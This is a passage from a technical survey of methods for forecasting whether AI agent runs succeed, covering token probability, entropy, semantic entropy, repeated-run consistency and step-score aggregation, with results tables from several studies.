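In practice, length makes the product of token probabilities far too low. King and colleagues, who used a separate open-weight model to compute the probability of each agent's actions, found that the product averaged 0.01 or less on all three of their benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where 73% of runs succeeded, its ECE was 0.73, the same as forecasting 0% for every run. Normalising for length by taking the geometric mean put the scores on a more sensible scale but did not make them much better at separating successful runs from failed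 ones. For the last action, the product had AUROCs of 0.47, 0.62 and 0.51 on the three benchmarks, and the geometric mean had 0.47, 0.61 and 0.46.

### Expected wording and useful actions

A token's probability measures how expected the token was, given the text before it. That is different from whether the action serves the task.

A correct action can have a low probability because there are several ways to write it. For example, `ls -la` and `ls -al` both give a detailed list of all the files in a folder. If the model gives each command a probability of 0.5, whichever one it writes gets a poor score. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which an airline agent correctly refused to cancel a reservation. The model's log-probabilities were low for two correct tool calls, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary prose.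 They were also low for phrases such as "change of plan" and "business class", which were central to the airline's cancellation rule.

In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) found that in some settings more probable calls were more often wrong. This happens when the wrong call contains a common or default value and the right one needs an unusual value. An operator who treats high probability as a good sign in such a setting will approve the wrong calls first. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using labelled examples from each new setting to check whether more probable calls are more often right or wrong.

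Earlier mistakes can also make an action look more certain than it should. If the agent fetches the wrong order in the second step of the refund example, that order's item number enters its input, and the agent only has to copy it into the final call. Every token of the call may then have a probability close to 1.

Token probability may still be related to success. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, suggest that a model tends to give its actions high probability in familiar situations, where it also tends to succeed, and that low probability can indicate an ambiguous or unfamiliar situation. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because these models' training does not tie the probability of the next action to the outcome of the task.

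### Cutting the action out of a completion

To score the action alone, software has to find where the action begins. The prompt in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* makes this easy for Bash tasks by requiring the model to write the label THOUGHT and its reasoning, then the label ACTION and a single command. A program can find the ACTION label, identify the command's first token, and keep the probabilities from that token to the end. Some tokens cross the boundary, such as one that combines a space with the command's first letters, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether to count them as part of the action.

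Even within the action, brackets, quotation marks and argument names mostly follow from the required format, so their probabilities are close to 1 and they dilute the average just as reasoning does. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a narrower span of only the argument values, which in the refund call would be the order number, the item number and the card.

A provider's own tool interface may return calls without token probabilities, which is why the agents in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* wrote their actions as text. The model generates tool calls as tokens too, but the provider converts them into structured objects before returning them. An operator who hosts an open-weight model can record the log-probabilities before this conversion. Writing actions as text has a drawback, because the agent may behave differently than it does with the tool interface it uses in deployment.

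Reasoning affects the score even when it lies outside the span, because it comes first and the model reads it before writing the action. The probability of the whole completion splits into two factors:

P(reasoning, action | history) = P(reasoning | history) × P(action | history, reasoning)

The action score contains only the second factor. Suppose the agent cannot tell which of two bottles the customer wants to return, and its reasoning settles on each of them half the time. Once the reasoning names a bottle, the agent copies that item number into the call with a probability of 0.99. The call then looks almost certain, but if the agent repeated the step from the beginning, it would choose the same bottle only about half the time:

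P(action | history) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50

The model was uncertain during its reasoning, perhaps only at the token where it first named a bottle. Averaging over the whole completion would dilute that token's effect on the score, and scoring the action alone would leave it out. Estimating P(action | history) properly means sampling the reasoning many times and counting how often each action follows, which is a form of self-consistency.

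It is unclear whether token probability forecasts success better when computed over the action alone or over the whole completion. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* scores only the action and leaves reasoning tokens, alone or together with the action, to future work. King and colleagues also score only actions, while *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* computes token probability over reasoning and actions together. None of these three studies compares the two spans on the same runs, and their models and tasks differ too much for a comparison across papers. A useful experiment would score the reasoning, the action and both together on the same completions, using the same aggregation rule.

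### Robot actions with no reasoning in front

Some models that control robots write no reasoning, so the action is the whole completion. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, and generates tokens that stand for movements. OpenVLA, one of four such models that Zollo and Zemel tested, writes seven tokens per action, one for each dimension of movement. Zollo and Zemel used the plain average of the chosen tokens' probabilities as a confidence score. They compared this score with whether the model succeeded at the whole task in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves household objects, using 500 trials for each set of tasks.

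OpenVLA's calibration improved sharply from the start of a task to about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed trials also tended to be widest around the middle. Zollo and Zemel attribute the later decline to the score measuring the model's confidence in its next movement rather than its chance of completing the task. After the robot has knocked over the bottle it was supposed to put on a rack, that confidence can still be high even though the chance of success may be close to zero.

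The halfway point is only known once a trial is over, so an operator could not apply this finding directly during a run. The result also comes from simulation and from models already adapted to these tasks. Still, it shows that removing the reasoning does not make action probability a forecast of the whole task.

Some of the miscalibration also came from the wording of the instruction. Zollo and Zemel generated 20 rewordings of each instruction and averaged the model's confidence across them, while the robot kept acting on the original. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40%, but the effect on other models was smaller and less consistent.

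### Whole-run probability on InterCode

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026) tested token probability over whole runs with three small open-weight models, two from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The models attempted 200 Bash, 1,014 SQL and 971 Python tasks from InterCode, with at most ten steps per run. The researchers averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a run, including the reasoning. They left out the final step if it only submitted the work, because such a step contains none of the solution.

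They then turned this average, *z*, into a forecast with a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*az* + *b*)))

The numbers *a* and *b* came from other runs of the same model on the same benchmark. For comparison, the researchers trained two probes, small classifiers that predict success from the model's activations. The one that did better in most cases, the action probe, averages the activations at the last token of each action over the run and compresses them to 64 numbers. The table gives the AUROC of token probability first and of the action probe second.

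| Model | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.78 |

The AUROC of token probability ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, and six of the nine values were within about 0.06 of 0.5, the score for guessing. DeepSeek's 0.45 on SQL may be an artifact of the method rather than a sign that higher probability went with failure. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each fifth of the data and then pooled the forecasts, which can push the AUROC of an uninformative signal slightly below 0.5.

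The logistic curve also explains how DeepSeek's forecasts for Bash tasks could be almost perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If the average probability has almost no relation to success, the best value of *a* is close to zero, so nearly every run gets the same forecast, which is the success rate. DeepSeek's Python runs show the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.002, the lowest in the study, and an AUROC of only 0.52.

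The action probe did better in all nine cases, but it had a considerable advantage because it learned from labelled outcomes and 64 numbers per run, while the token-probability forecast used only one number. A calibrator with 48 features computed from the same token probabilities reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.80, so much of the forecast's weakness comes from reducing a run to one average. The activations also reflect the text of the task, and each model attempted each task once, so the probe may partly have learned which kinds of task the model tends to fail. The Bash results are less precise than the others because DeepSeek solved only about 45 of the 200 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about ±0.1 on an AUROC near 0.5.

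The study did not compute a separate probability score for the action, so it does not show whether action probability would have done better than whole-run probability. The probe's use of the last action token is not evidence that it would have, because activations contain far more information than the probability of the token the model chose.

### A small open model in place of a closed one

When a provider withholds token probabilities, an operator can run the context and the agent's action through a small open-weight model and record the probability it assigns to the action. This method, known as teacher forcing, takes a single pass because the text already exists. The score reflects the small model's probabilities rather than the agent's, so it can be low just because the two models tend to produce different text.

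Zhao and colleagues mainly used this method to predict whether an individual action was correct. They tested five agents without naming the models behind them, including two sizes of a closed frontier model. Most of the scores came from the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B. Besides the plain likelihood of the argument values, they used a score that corrects for values the small model would find likely whatever the customer had asked for. They call it request-PMI, for pointwise mutual information:

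request-PMI = log P(values | context with the request) − log P(values | context without the request)

Suppose an agent books a flight, and the small model gives the value "economy" a probability of 0.90 with the request and 0.85 without it. The request-PMI, which is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, is only 0.06, so the request provided little evidence for this value. A flight number with a probability of 0.60 with the request and 0.001 without it scores 6.4. The flight number therefore ranks above "economy" on request-PMI, despite its lower plain likelihood, because the model gave it almost no probability without the request.

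In a third method, the researchers asked the small model whether the call was correct and used the probability of "YES" as the score. This is P(True) with another model as the judge. The table compares the methods, with Qwen3-32B as the small model, to one closed agent's stated confidence. The values are AUROCs for predicting whether the action was correct.

| Actions | Likelihood of argument values | Request-PMI | Probability of "YES" | Agent's stated confidence |
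|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM, function calls | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| BFCL v3, function calls | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| NESTFUL, calls that build on each other | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| BFCL, a required argument withheld | 0.57 | not defined | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| BFCL, basic multi-turn requests | 0.63 | not defined | 0.73 | 0.70 |

No method was best throughout. Likelihood was better at detecting wrong argument values, while the "YES" probability was better for broader judgements about whether the action was right. However, the "YES" result on xLAM fell to near chance when the researchers counted only the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". On roughly 95% of xLAM problems, the agent gave the same call five times, so agreement between samples could not distinguish right calls from wrong ones. The small model's likelihood still had an AUROC of 0.72 on those problems.

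Likelihood worked about as well with Qwen3-14B as with Qwen3-32B, with AUROCs within 0.015 of each other in all six comparisons. But the larger model was significantly better at the "YES" judgement in six of nine comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also found that using the probability of Qwen3-32B's verdict instead of its written confidence raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets.

These results do not always hold for whole runs. When Zhao and colleagues combined the likelihood and "YES" scores and pooled them over each run, the AUROC for task success was 0.64 on InterCode's Bash tasks. On AppWorld, where agents write Python to operate simulated apps, it was 0.39 with the mean over steps and 0.47 with the minimum. Run length predicted success better there, with an AUROC of 0.61. A plausible reason for the low AUROCs on AppWorld is that most failed steps produce an error message,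 so an agent can notice a bad action, correct it and still succeed.

An experiment with feedback supports this distinction. Zhao and colleagues added the combined score to each tool result so that the agent could use it in its next step. Success on the Bash tasks rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, compared with 44.0% when the agent saw random numbers instead. Many mistakes on these tasks produce a plausible but wrong result with no error message, so the score could give the agent new information. On AppWorld, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers raised it to 72.7%, so the content of the score apparently made no difference.

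King and colleagues tested the method directly against task success on SWE-bench Verified, EnterpriseOps-Gym (office tasks in business software) and SkillsBench (long tasks that come with written instructions for the agent). The length-normalised probability of the last action ranked runs better than chance only on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where its AUROC was 0.61. The researchers also tried scoring the first action, the average over all actions and the least probable action, but no variant, with or without length normalisation, had an AUROC above 0.62 on any of the three benchmarks.

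On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, asking the same Qwen model for the probability of success worked better than using its probability for the agent's action. Asking gave an AUROC of 0.65 on SkillsBench and 0.60 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where it did not work better. On the first two benchmarks, the model therefore had some ability to recognise success that its probability for the action did not capture.

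The small model may not have the same context as the agent, which is part of the difficulty. Many closed models do not expose their reasoning, so King and colleagues had to score actions without the reasoning that led to them. The small model could then give a low probability to an action that followed naturally from a hidden plan. They left out the token-based method for runs in Codex and Claude Code, two commercial coding agents, because it would have required reconstructing the exact input at every step. Zhao and colleagues' better results on single calls are consistent with this explanation, since a wrong argument is often visible from the call and the request. However, the two studies also differ in models, tasks and spans.

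### Comparing a trained model with its starting point

Oh and colleagues try to separate useful actions from merely common wording by comparing the probabilities that two versions of the same model assign to a phrase. One version has been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The reference version is the model before that training, or the nearest available substitute. A phrase with high probability under both versions is probably just ordinary language, but if its probability is much higher under the trained version, training may have favoured it because it helps.

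This has a basis in the theory of reinforcement learning. Training commonly balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected future return after choosing token *a* in situation *s*, *V*(*s*) the value of the situation before the choice, and *β* the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model π* then satisfies:

π*(*a* | *s*) = π_ref(*a* | *s*) × exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / *β*)

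Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score that Oh and colleagues call progress advantage:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) = *β* × ln(π*(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*))

The left side is the token's advantage, meaning how much choosing it improves on the situation's value before the choice. The formula also holds when a customer or tool could reply in several ways, because *Q* averages over the possible replies. If the trained model gives a tool name a probability of 0.40 and the reference gives it 0.05, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.08. A common word with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 gets only 0.02, although plain token probability would rank it higher.

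The derivation assumes that training reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge can hardly be checked for released models. Developers also rarely publish the exact version from which reinforcement learning started. To test how much the starting version matters, they trained a small Qwen model on two puzzle games and used progress advantage to choose one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, they picked a successful attempt every time when the reference was the exact starting version. With an earlier base model as the reference, they did only 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random. In the other game, where moves sometimes fail by chance, the choice of reference made little difference.

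On τ²-bench, progress advantage forecast task success with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87 on airline tasks and between 0.66 and 0.72 on retail tasks, across four open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Three confidence scores that use only the trained model ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 on airline tasks and from 0.29 to 0.61 on retail tasks. Progress advantage also did better on average than the log-probability of either version of the model alone, a comparison that comes closer to testing whether using both versions helps.

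These figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because Oh and colleagues chose the best-performing aggregation rule for each application. They report, though, that a single fixed rule still beat the other confidence scores. The airline results come from only 50 tasks per model. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 17 of them, so the method's AUROC of 0.87 on its runs is not clearly different from the best alternative's 0.84. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to judge the runs, reached 0.85 to 0.90 on retail tasks for three of the four models, well above progress advantage, but did worse than progress advantage on airline tasks for three of the four.

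The pair of models can also score another agent's runs. When both versions of the Gemma model were used to score runs on airline tasks, the AUROC was 0.75 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.73 for Qwen3-14B. An operator could in principle use such a pair to score a closed agent, and unlike most of Zhao and colleagues' scores, this method has been tested on whole tasks. But both Qwen models are open-weight, so the test did not involve the missing reasoning that hampered King and colleagues.

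## Entropy of the next-token distribution

Token probability depends only on the token the model wrote. Token entropy also takes account of the tokens it could have written instead. If *pᵥ* is the probability of token *v* at some position, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, the entropy at that position is:

*H* = −Σᵥ *pᵥ* ln *pᵥ*

Entropy is the probability-weighted average of −ln *p* over all possible next tokens, measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. It does not depend on which token the model draws. *ARES* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, describes entropy as a property of the decision and not of its outcome. If the model draws a token with a probability of 0.10 instead of one with 0.60, the token probability is six times lower but the entropy is the same.

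Entropy depends on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution to make sampling more or less random. Halving the temperature changes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.69 and 0.31, so entropies are comparable only at the same temperature.

### What entropy adds to the chosen token's probability

Suppose the agent in the refund example is about to write the token that decides which item the customer returns, and there are five candidates. In both rows of the table, the token it writes has a probability of 0.60. The remaining 0.40 is on one other candidate in the first row and spread over the other four in the second.

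| Probabilities of the five candidates | Chosen token | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 nats | 0.58 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.23 nats | 0.24 |

The last column puts entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. It divides the entropy by ln 5, or 1.61, which is the highest possible value for five candidates, and subtracts the result from 1:

confidence = 1 − *H* / ln 5

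This confidence is not a probability of being right. When two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the confidence is 0.57, or 0.77 if the score allows for twenty candidates and so divides the entropy by ln 20.

With *c* for the probability of the chosen token, entropy splits into two parts:

*H* = [−*c* ln *c* − (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *c*) × *H*_alt

The part in brackets depends only on *c* and is 0.67 in both rows. *H*_alt is the entropy of the alternatives alone, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. It is zero when there is one alternative and ln 4, or 1.39, when there are four equally likely ones. In the second row, this adds 0.40 × 1.39 = 0.55 nats. *HALT* (2026), which uses token probabilities to detect false statements, includes *H*_alt as a separate score.

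Only testing can show whether this addition improves a forecast. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the chosen token would have a 60% chance of being right in both rows, however many alternatives there were. A wide spread can improve the forecast only if it also indicates something else, such as that the model is in an unfamiliar situation.

Entropy adds little information beyond *c* when *c* is close to 1, which is common in tool calls. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) measured an average token probability of 0.97 in function calls by eight small open-weight models, compared with 0.71 in their answers to factual questions. If *c* is 0.97 and there are four other possible tokens, the second part of the formula is at most 0.04 nats.

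### Entropy over the top K tokens

Calculating the entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. Interfaces that provide probabilities usually return only the *K* most likely tokens at each position. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* used *K* = 5. It rescaled the five probabilities to add up to 1, computed the confidence above with ln *K*, and averaged it over the action span.

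Rescaling discards information about how much probability lay outside the list. Suppose the interface returns probabilities of 0.48, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and twenty other tokens have 0.01 each. The full entropy is 2.08 nats. Dividing the five values by their sum, 0.80, gives one value of 0.60 and four of 0.10, so the computed entropy is 1.23 nats, the same as in the second row of the table. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), a study of errors in text recognition, treats the missing probability as one extra candidate. That gives 1.48 nats here, which is still too low because it counts twenty tokens as one.

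Calculating entropy from only the 20 most likely tokens usually loses little information. Those tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across the 12 models in *HALT*, and *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 entropy and entropy over the full distribution. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) measured an average missing probability of 0.00022 on a frontier model whose interface returns at most 20 tokens, but it used only 120 positions.

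An operator can also calculate the largest possible error. The missing entropy is greatest when the missing probability *Q* is spread evenly over the *M* remaining tokens, and it then equals *Q* ln(*M* / *Q*). With *M* = 200,000, this maximum is less than 0.005 nats for *Q* = 0.00022 but 0.76 nats for *Q* = 0.05. Averages can be misleading because the probability outside the list tends to be largest where the model is least certain.

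### From tokens to a step

A step's entropy is usually computed as the mean over its tokens, and this mean is often tiny. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) reports one run by a web agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B, in which mean entropy was 0.0297 nats in the first step and 0.0077 in the last. The few uncertain tokens in the last step were mostly screen coordinates and free-text summaries. Averaging dilutes the tokens that matter, as it does with token probability. One token at 1.23 nats among 159 completely certain ones would also give a mean of 0.0077.

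Maximum token entropy avoids this dilution by taking only the most uncertain token in the step. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computed it for web-research agents alongside the step's entropy. The most uncertain token is not necessarily the least likely one. For example, a token with a probability of 0.40 and only one alternative is less likely than the chosen token in the second row of the table, but its position has lower entropy. Like the minimum token probability, the maximum entropy can come from a harmless choice of words in the reasoning, and it tends to rise as the text gets longer.

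Some evidence suggests that mean entropy contains information about the attempt as well as the task. *ExTra* (2026) examined 600 partial solutions to hard reasoning problems and compared each only with others for the same problem. Partial solutions with lower mean entropy were more likely to lead to a correct answer, but the correlation was only −0.229. Mean entropy was still the best of 21 measures, and the problems involved no tools or environment. In agents' finished runs, entropy usually forecasts success less well than stated confidence, as a later section describes.

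### Different wordings and confident errors

Like token probability, entropy reflects differences in wording that leave the action unchanged. Ye and colleagues describe a function call in which Qwen2.5-7B added an argument, year=1882, that the correct call did not contain. The model gave nearly every token a probability close to 1. One of the few exceptions was the choice between double and single quotation marks, which mean the same thing in Python. When the researchers sampled the call again, the samples differed only in such details and all repeated the mistake. The choice of quotation marks therefore raised the entropy without affecting what the call did, and there was very little other uncertainty to indicate the error.

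If every text corresponds to exactly one action, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

*H*(text) = *H*(action) + *H*(text | action)

The last term is the uncertainty about how an action will be worded once the action is chosen. An operator wants only *H*(action), which can't be calculated from the probabilities at a single position. The operator can estimate it by sampling several times and grouping the results by action.

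### Semantic entropy

For answers to questions, the best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. The model answers the same question several times. A second model then judges whether each answer in a pair follows from the other, and if so the two go into the same group. With *P*(*g*) for the probability of group *g*, the score is:

SE = −Σ_g *P*(*g*) ln *P*(*g*)

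*P*(*g*) can be the share of samples in group *g* or the sum of their sequence probabilities. Suppose ten sampled messages to a customer all use different words, but six promise a refund to the credit card and four promise shop credit. Their entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when each string is counted separately, and 0.67 nats when they are grouped by meaning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes in its survey of these methods that the estimate tends to be too low with few samples, since rare meanings may not appear.

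Semantic entropy worked less well on function calls. Ye and colleagues drew ten samples for each request in several single-turn parts of BFCL. Grouping calls by whether one follows from the other did substantially worse than grouping only identical strings, probably because that relation makes little sense for code. On the combined tasks, the AUROC for predicting whether a call was correct was 0.72 with identical strings and 0.74 when they parsed each call and ignored the order of its arguments. The sequence probability of a single call reached 0.76 without extra samples. With 30 samples or a higher temperature, semantic entropy did about as well as sequence probability on requests that the available functions could answer.

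This result arises largely because the model is nearly certain about most tokens. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups on function calls and 6.4 on factual questions, so there was less disagreement for sampling to detect on function calls.

### Ten runs for every HotpotQA question

An agent can also vary between runs in what it looks up and in which order, and repeating the whole run is one way to measure this. Self-consistency, in its simplest form, is the share of runs that end with the most common answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested such measures on 200 HotpotQA questions. Four models each attempted every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agent could search ten paragraphs by keyword, open a paragraph, or give its answer. Two of the paragraphs contained the necessary facts.

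Mehta counted the different action sequences in the ten runs and computed the entropy of the runs' final answers. The average number of different sequences ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for detecting questions on which the most common answer was wrong.

| Model | Runs correct | Correct, at most 2 sequences | Correct, 4 or more sequences | AUROC |
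|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.619 |

These AUROCs are probably a little too high, because Mehta reported the best measure for each model, which was the number of sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the answers for the others. They also apply to questions rather than individual runs. All ten runs of a question share one score, so the score can't be used to tell good runs from bad ones on the same question.

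Much of the relation between varied behaviour and success comes from question difficulty. Mehta measured a question's difficulty by how often all four models answered it correctly, then checked whether more varied behaviour still went with lower accuracy after controlling for difficulty. The correlation was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to its being consistent and right on most questions. The test may also be too strict, because each model's own results were part of the measure of difficulty.

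Agreement was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for choosing one. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it to 87–88% for three of the models, but left 38–46% of questions unanswered. For Gemini, accuracy rose by barely one point.

An agent's repeated errors limit both uses. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, a model followed at most two sequences and its most common answer was wrong. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example from the same benchmark, in which all five sampled answers stated that the university where a singing group had formed was not in the documents. The expected answer was Indiana University, but self-consistency indicated no uncertainty. Mehta estimates that about 30% of the consistent errors on hard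 questions were correct answers that the grader marked wrong because they were in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

### When two actions count as the same

Two answers to a factual question are equivalent if they name the same thing, but there is no such simple test for actions. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) computed entropy at four levels: the exact string, a standardised form of the action, groups of similar strings, and broad families of actions. In the refund example, two calls that differ only in their spacing are different strings but the same standardised action, so entropy over exact strings would count a harmless difference as uncertainty. Returns of two different bottles would belong to the same family, so entropy over families would hide the fact that one of them is a mistake.

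Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, compared two ways of deciding whether actions count as equal, using GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B on three benchmarks with ten runs per task. Requiring the arguments to match as well as the action names gave an average AUROC of 0.811 for predicting whether at least half of a task's runs would succeed. Comparing only the names gave 0.794. Arguments mattered most in ALFWorld, where about half of all steps are "go to" and the name alone doesn't identify the destination. In AppWorld, which has many distinct operations, names alone did slightly better.

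Action sequences are also hard to compare between runs, because one extra look around the room makes a run's sequence differ from the others and moves every later action by one position. Counting unique sequences, as Mehta did, had an average AUROC of only 0.632 in Ma and colleagues' experiments and was close to chance on AppWorld. Ma and colleagues instead compare the actions that different runs took in the same situation, whenever it occurred. A situation's consistency is the share of pairs of runs that chose the same action, and the task's score is a weighted average over all situations. A situation that only one run reached counts as zero.

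In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a salt shaker on a cabinet. Five of the ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agreed on the first action, a consistency of 0.44. Despite the early disagreement, the runs later converged and ended with identical actions, and all ten succeeded.

Consistent failure was common in WebShop, an online shop where nearly every run consists of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying. Ma and colleagues' AUROCs were 0.64 to 0.72 in WebShop, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 in ALFWorld. Run length may explain part of the ALFWorld result, because failed runs there were two to three times as long as successful ones, and long runs have more chances to reach situations that no other run reaches.

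Another option is to have a language model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* gave the judge two complete runs but not the benchmark's verdict. In a check of 1,365 pairs against the final databases, 88% of the pairs the judge called equivalent were equivalent, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs. Even so, the resulting agreement score had an AUROC of 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 11% of these tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other.

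### What repeated runs cost

Token entropy needs no extra model calls, whereas measuring agreement between ten runs costs roughly ten times as much as a single run. Repeated runs are affordable for short HotpotQA tasks, where Mehta puts the cost of three runs at 0.03 to 0.15 dollars per question. Ma and colleagues spent about 245 dollars on GPT-5.4-mini for 502 tasks, or nearly 0.50 dollars per task. Long software repairs would cost far more.

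Repeated runs also have to finish before an operator can compare their outcomes, so Li and colleagues exclude agreement from their study of early warnings. Each run needs its own copy of the environment. If ten runs of the refund agent shared the shop's real database, the first would file the return and the other nine would find it already there.

Further attempts may also fail to improve accuracy even when agreement between answers predicts correctness well. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested a small Qwen model that answered a prompt, then answered three rewordings of it, and replaced its first answer if fewer than half of the new answers matched it. The agreement score separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Yet every task ended with the same result as a single attempt, at 4.32 times the number of model calls. The change in accuracy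 equals the share of tasks on which a replacement corrects an error minus the share on which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so detecting every error doesn't improve accuracy if the replacements are also wrong.

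## Combining step scores into one forecast for the run

Most of the signals described so far give a score for each step, but an operator deciding whether to accept a refund or a software repair needs one forecast for the whole run. An aggregation rule turns the step scores into that forecast. Suppose an agent finishes a run with step scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The table shows the forecasts for this run and two others under four common rules.

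| Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Last step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 in each of four steps | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 in each of ten steps | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

An operator who accepts every run with a forecast above 0.75 would accept the run in the top row under the mean and last-step rules, but reject it under the minimum and the product. The last-step rule ranks that run first, while the other three rank it last. The product ranks the ten-step run below the run with four steps at 0.80, even though each of the ten steps scores above 0.80.

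### What each rule assumes about failure

Taking the mean assumes that confident steps can make up for a doubtful one. That may be reasonable if the agent has many chances to correct itself, but the mean can hide a single fatal mistake in a long run. One step at 0.40 among 49 steps at 0.95 still gives a mean of 0.94.

Taking the minimum assumes the opposite, that one bad step is enough to ruin a run. If the lowest score is 0.40, a run with one step at that score gets the same forecast as a run with ten such steps. Long runs also tend to have lower minimums just because they contain more steps.

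An operator who uses only the last score assumes that the agent has noticed any earlier mistake by the end. This assumption fails if the agent fetched the wrong order in its second step and then confidently filed a return for it.

The product of the step scores is the probability that the run succeeds if every step has to succeed, no mistake can be repaired, and success at one step does not change the probability of success at another. It gives long runs much lower forecasts, as the ten-step run shows.

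For scores between 0 and 1, the product is never higher than the minimum, and the minimum is never higher than the mean or the last score, so changing the rule raises or lowers the forecasts as a whole.

### Adding up the uncertainty of a run

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, express several of these rules as parts of one formula. They define the uncertainty of a run as a sum over everything that was uncertain in it, where *U* can be entropy or negative log-probability:

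*U*(run) = *U*(task and request) + Σₜ [*U*(action *t* | everything before it) + *U*(reply *t* | action and state)]

Summing the negative log-probabilities of the actions is the product rule on a logarithmic scale. If the four scores in the example are treated as action probabilities, their negative logs are 0.105, 0.916, 0.105 and 0.051 nats. These add up to 1.18, and exp(−1.18) is 0.31. The value for the most uncertain step, here 0.916, can't exceed the total, and a weighted average of the steps can't exceed that value, so rules that use the maximum or an average leave out part of the run's uncertainty. Most of these rules also leave out the request and the replies.

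This total measures how unpredictable the run was, not how likely it was to fail. If the refund agent asks which of two bottles the customer wants to return, the customer's unpredictable reply adds to the total. An agent that guesses without asking avoids that increase but is more likely to return the wrong bottle. Oh and colleagues recognise this difficulty and describe how to model uncertainty that an agent can reduce by asking or searching as an open challenge.

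They require only that successful runs have lower uncertainty on average than failed ones. In a small test on τ²-bench, with agents built on GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, they averaged three signals over each run: negative log-probability, token entropy and stated confidence. AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. The test covered only the agent's own actions, so it does not show how well the full formula would forecast success.

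### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated product

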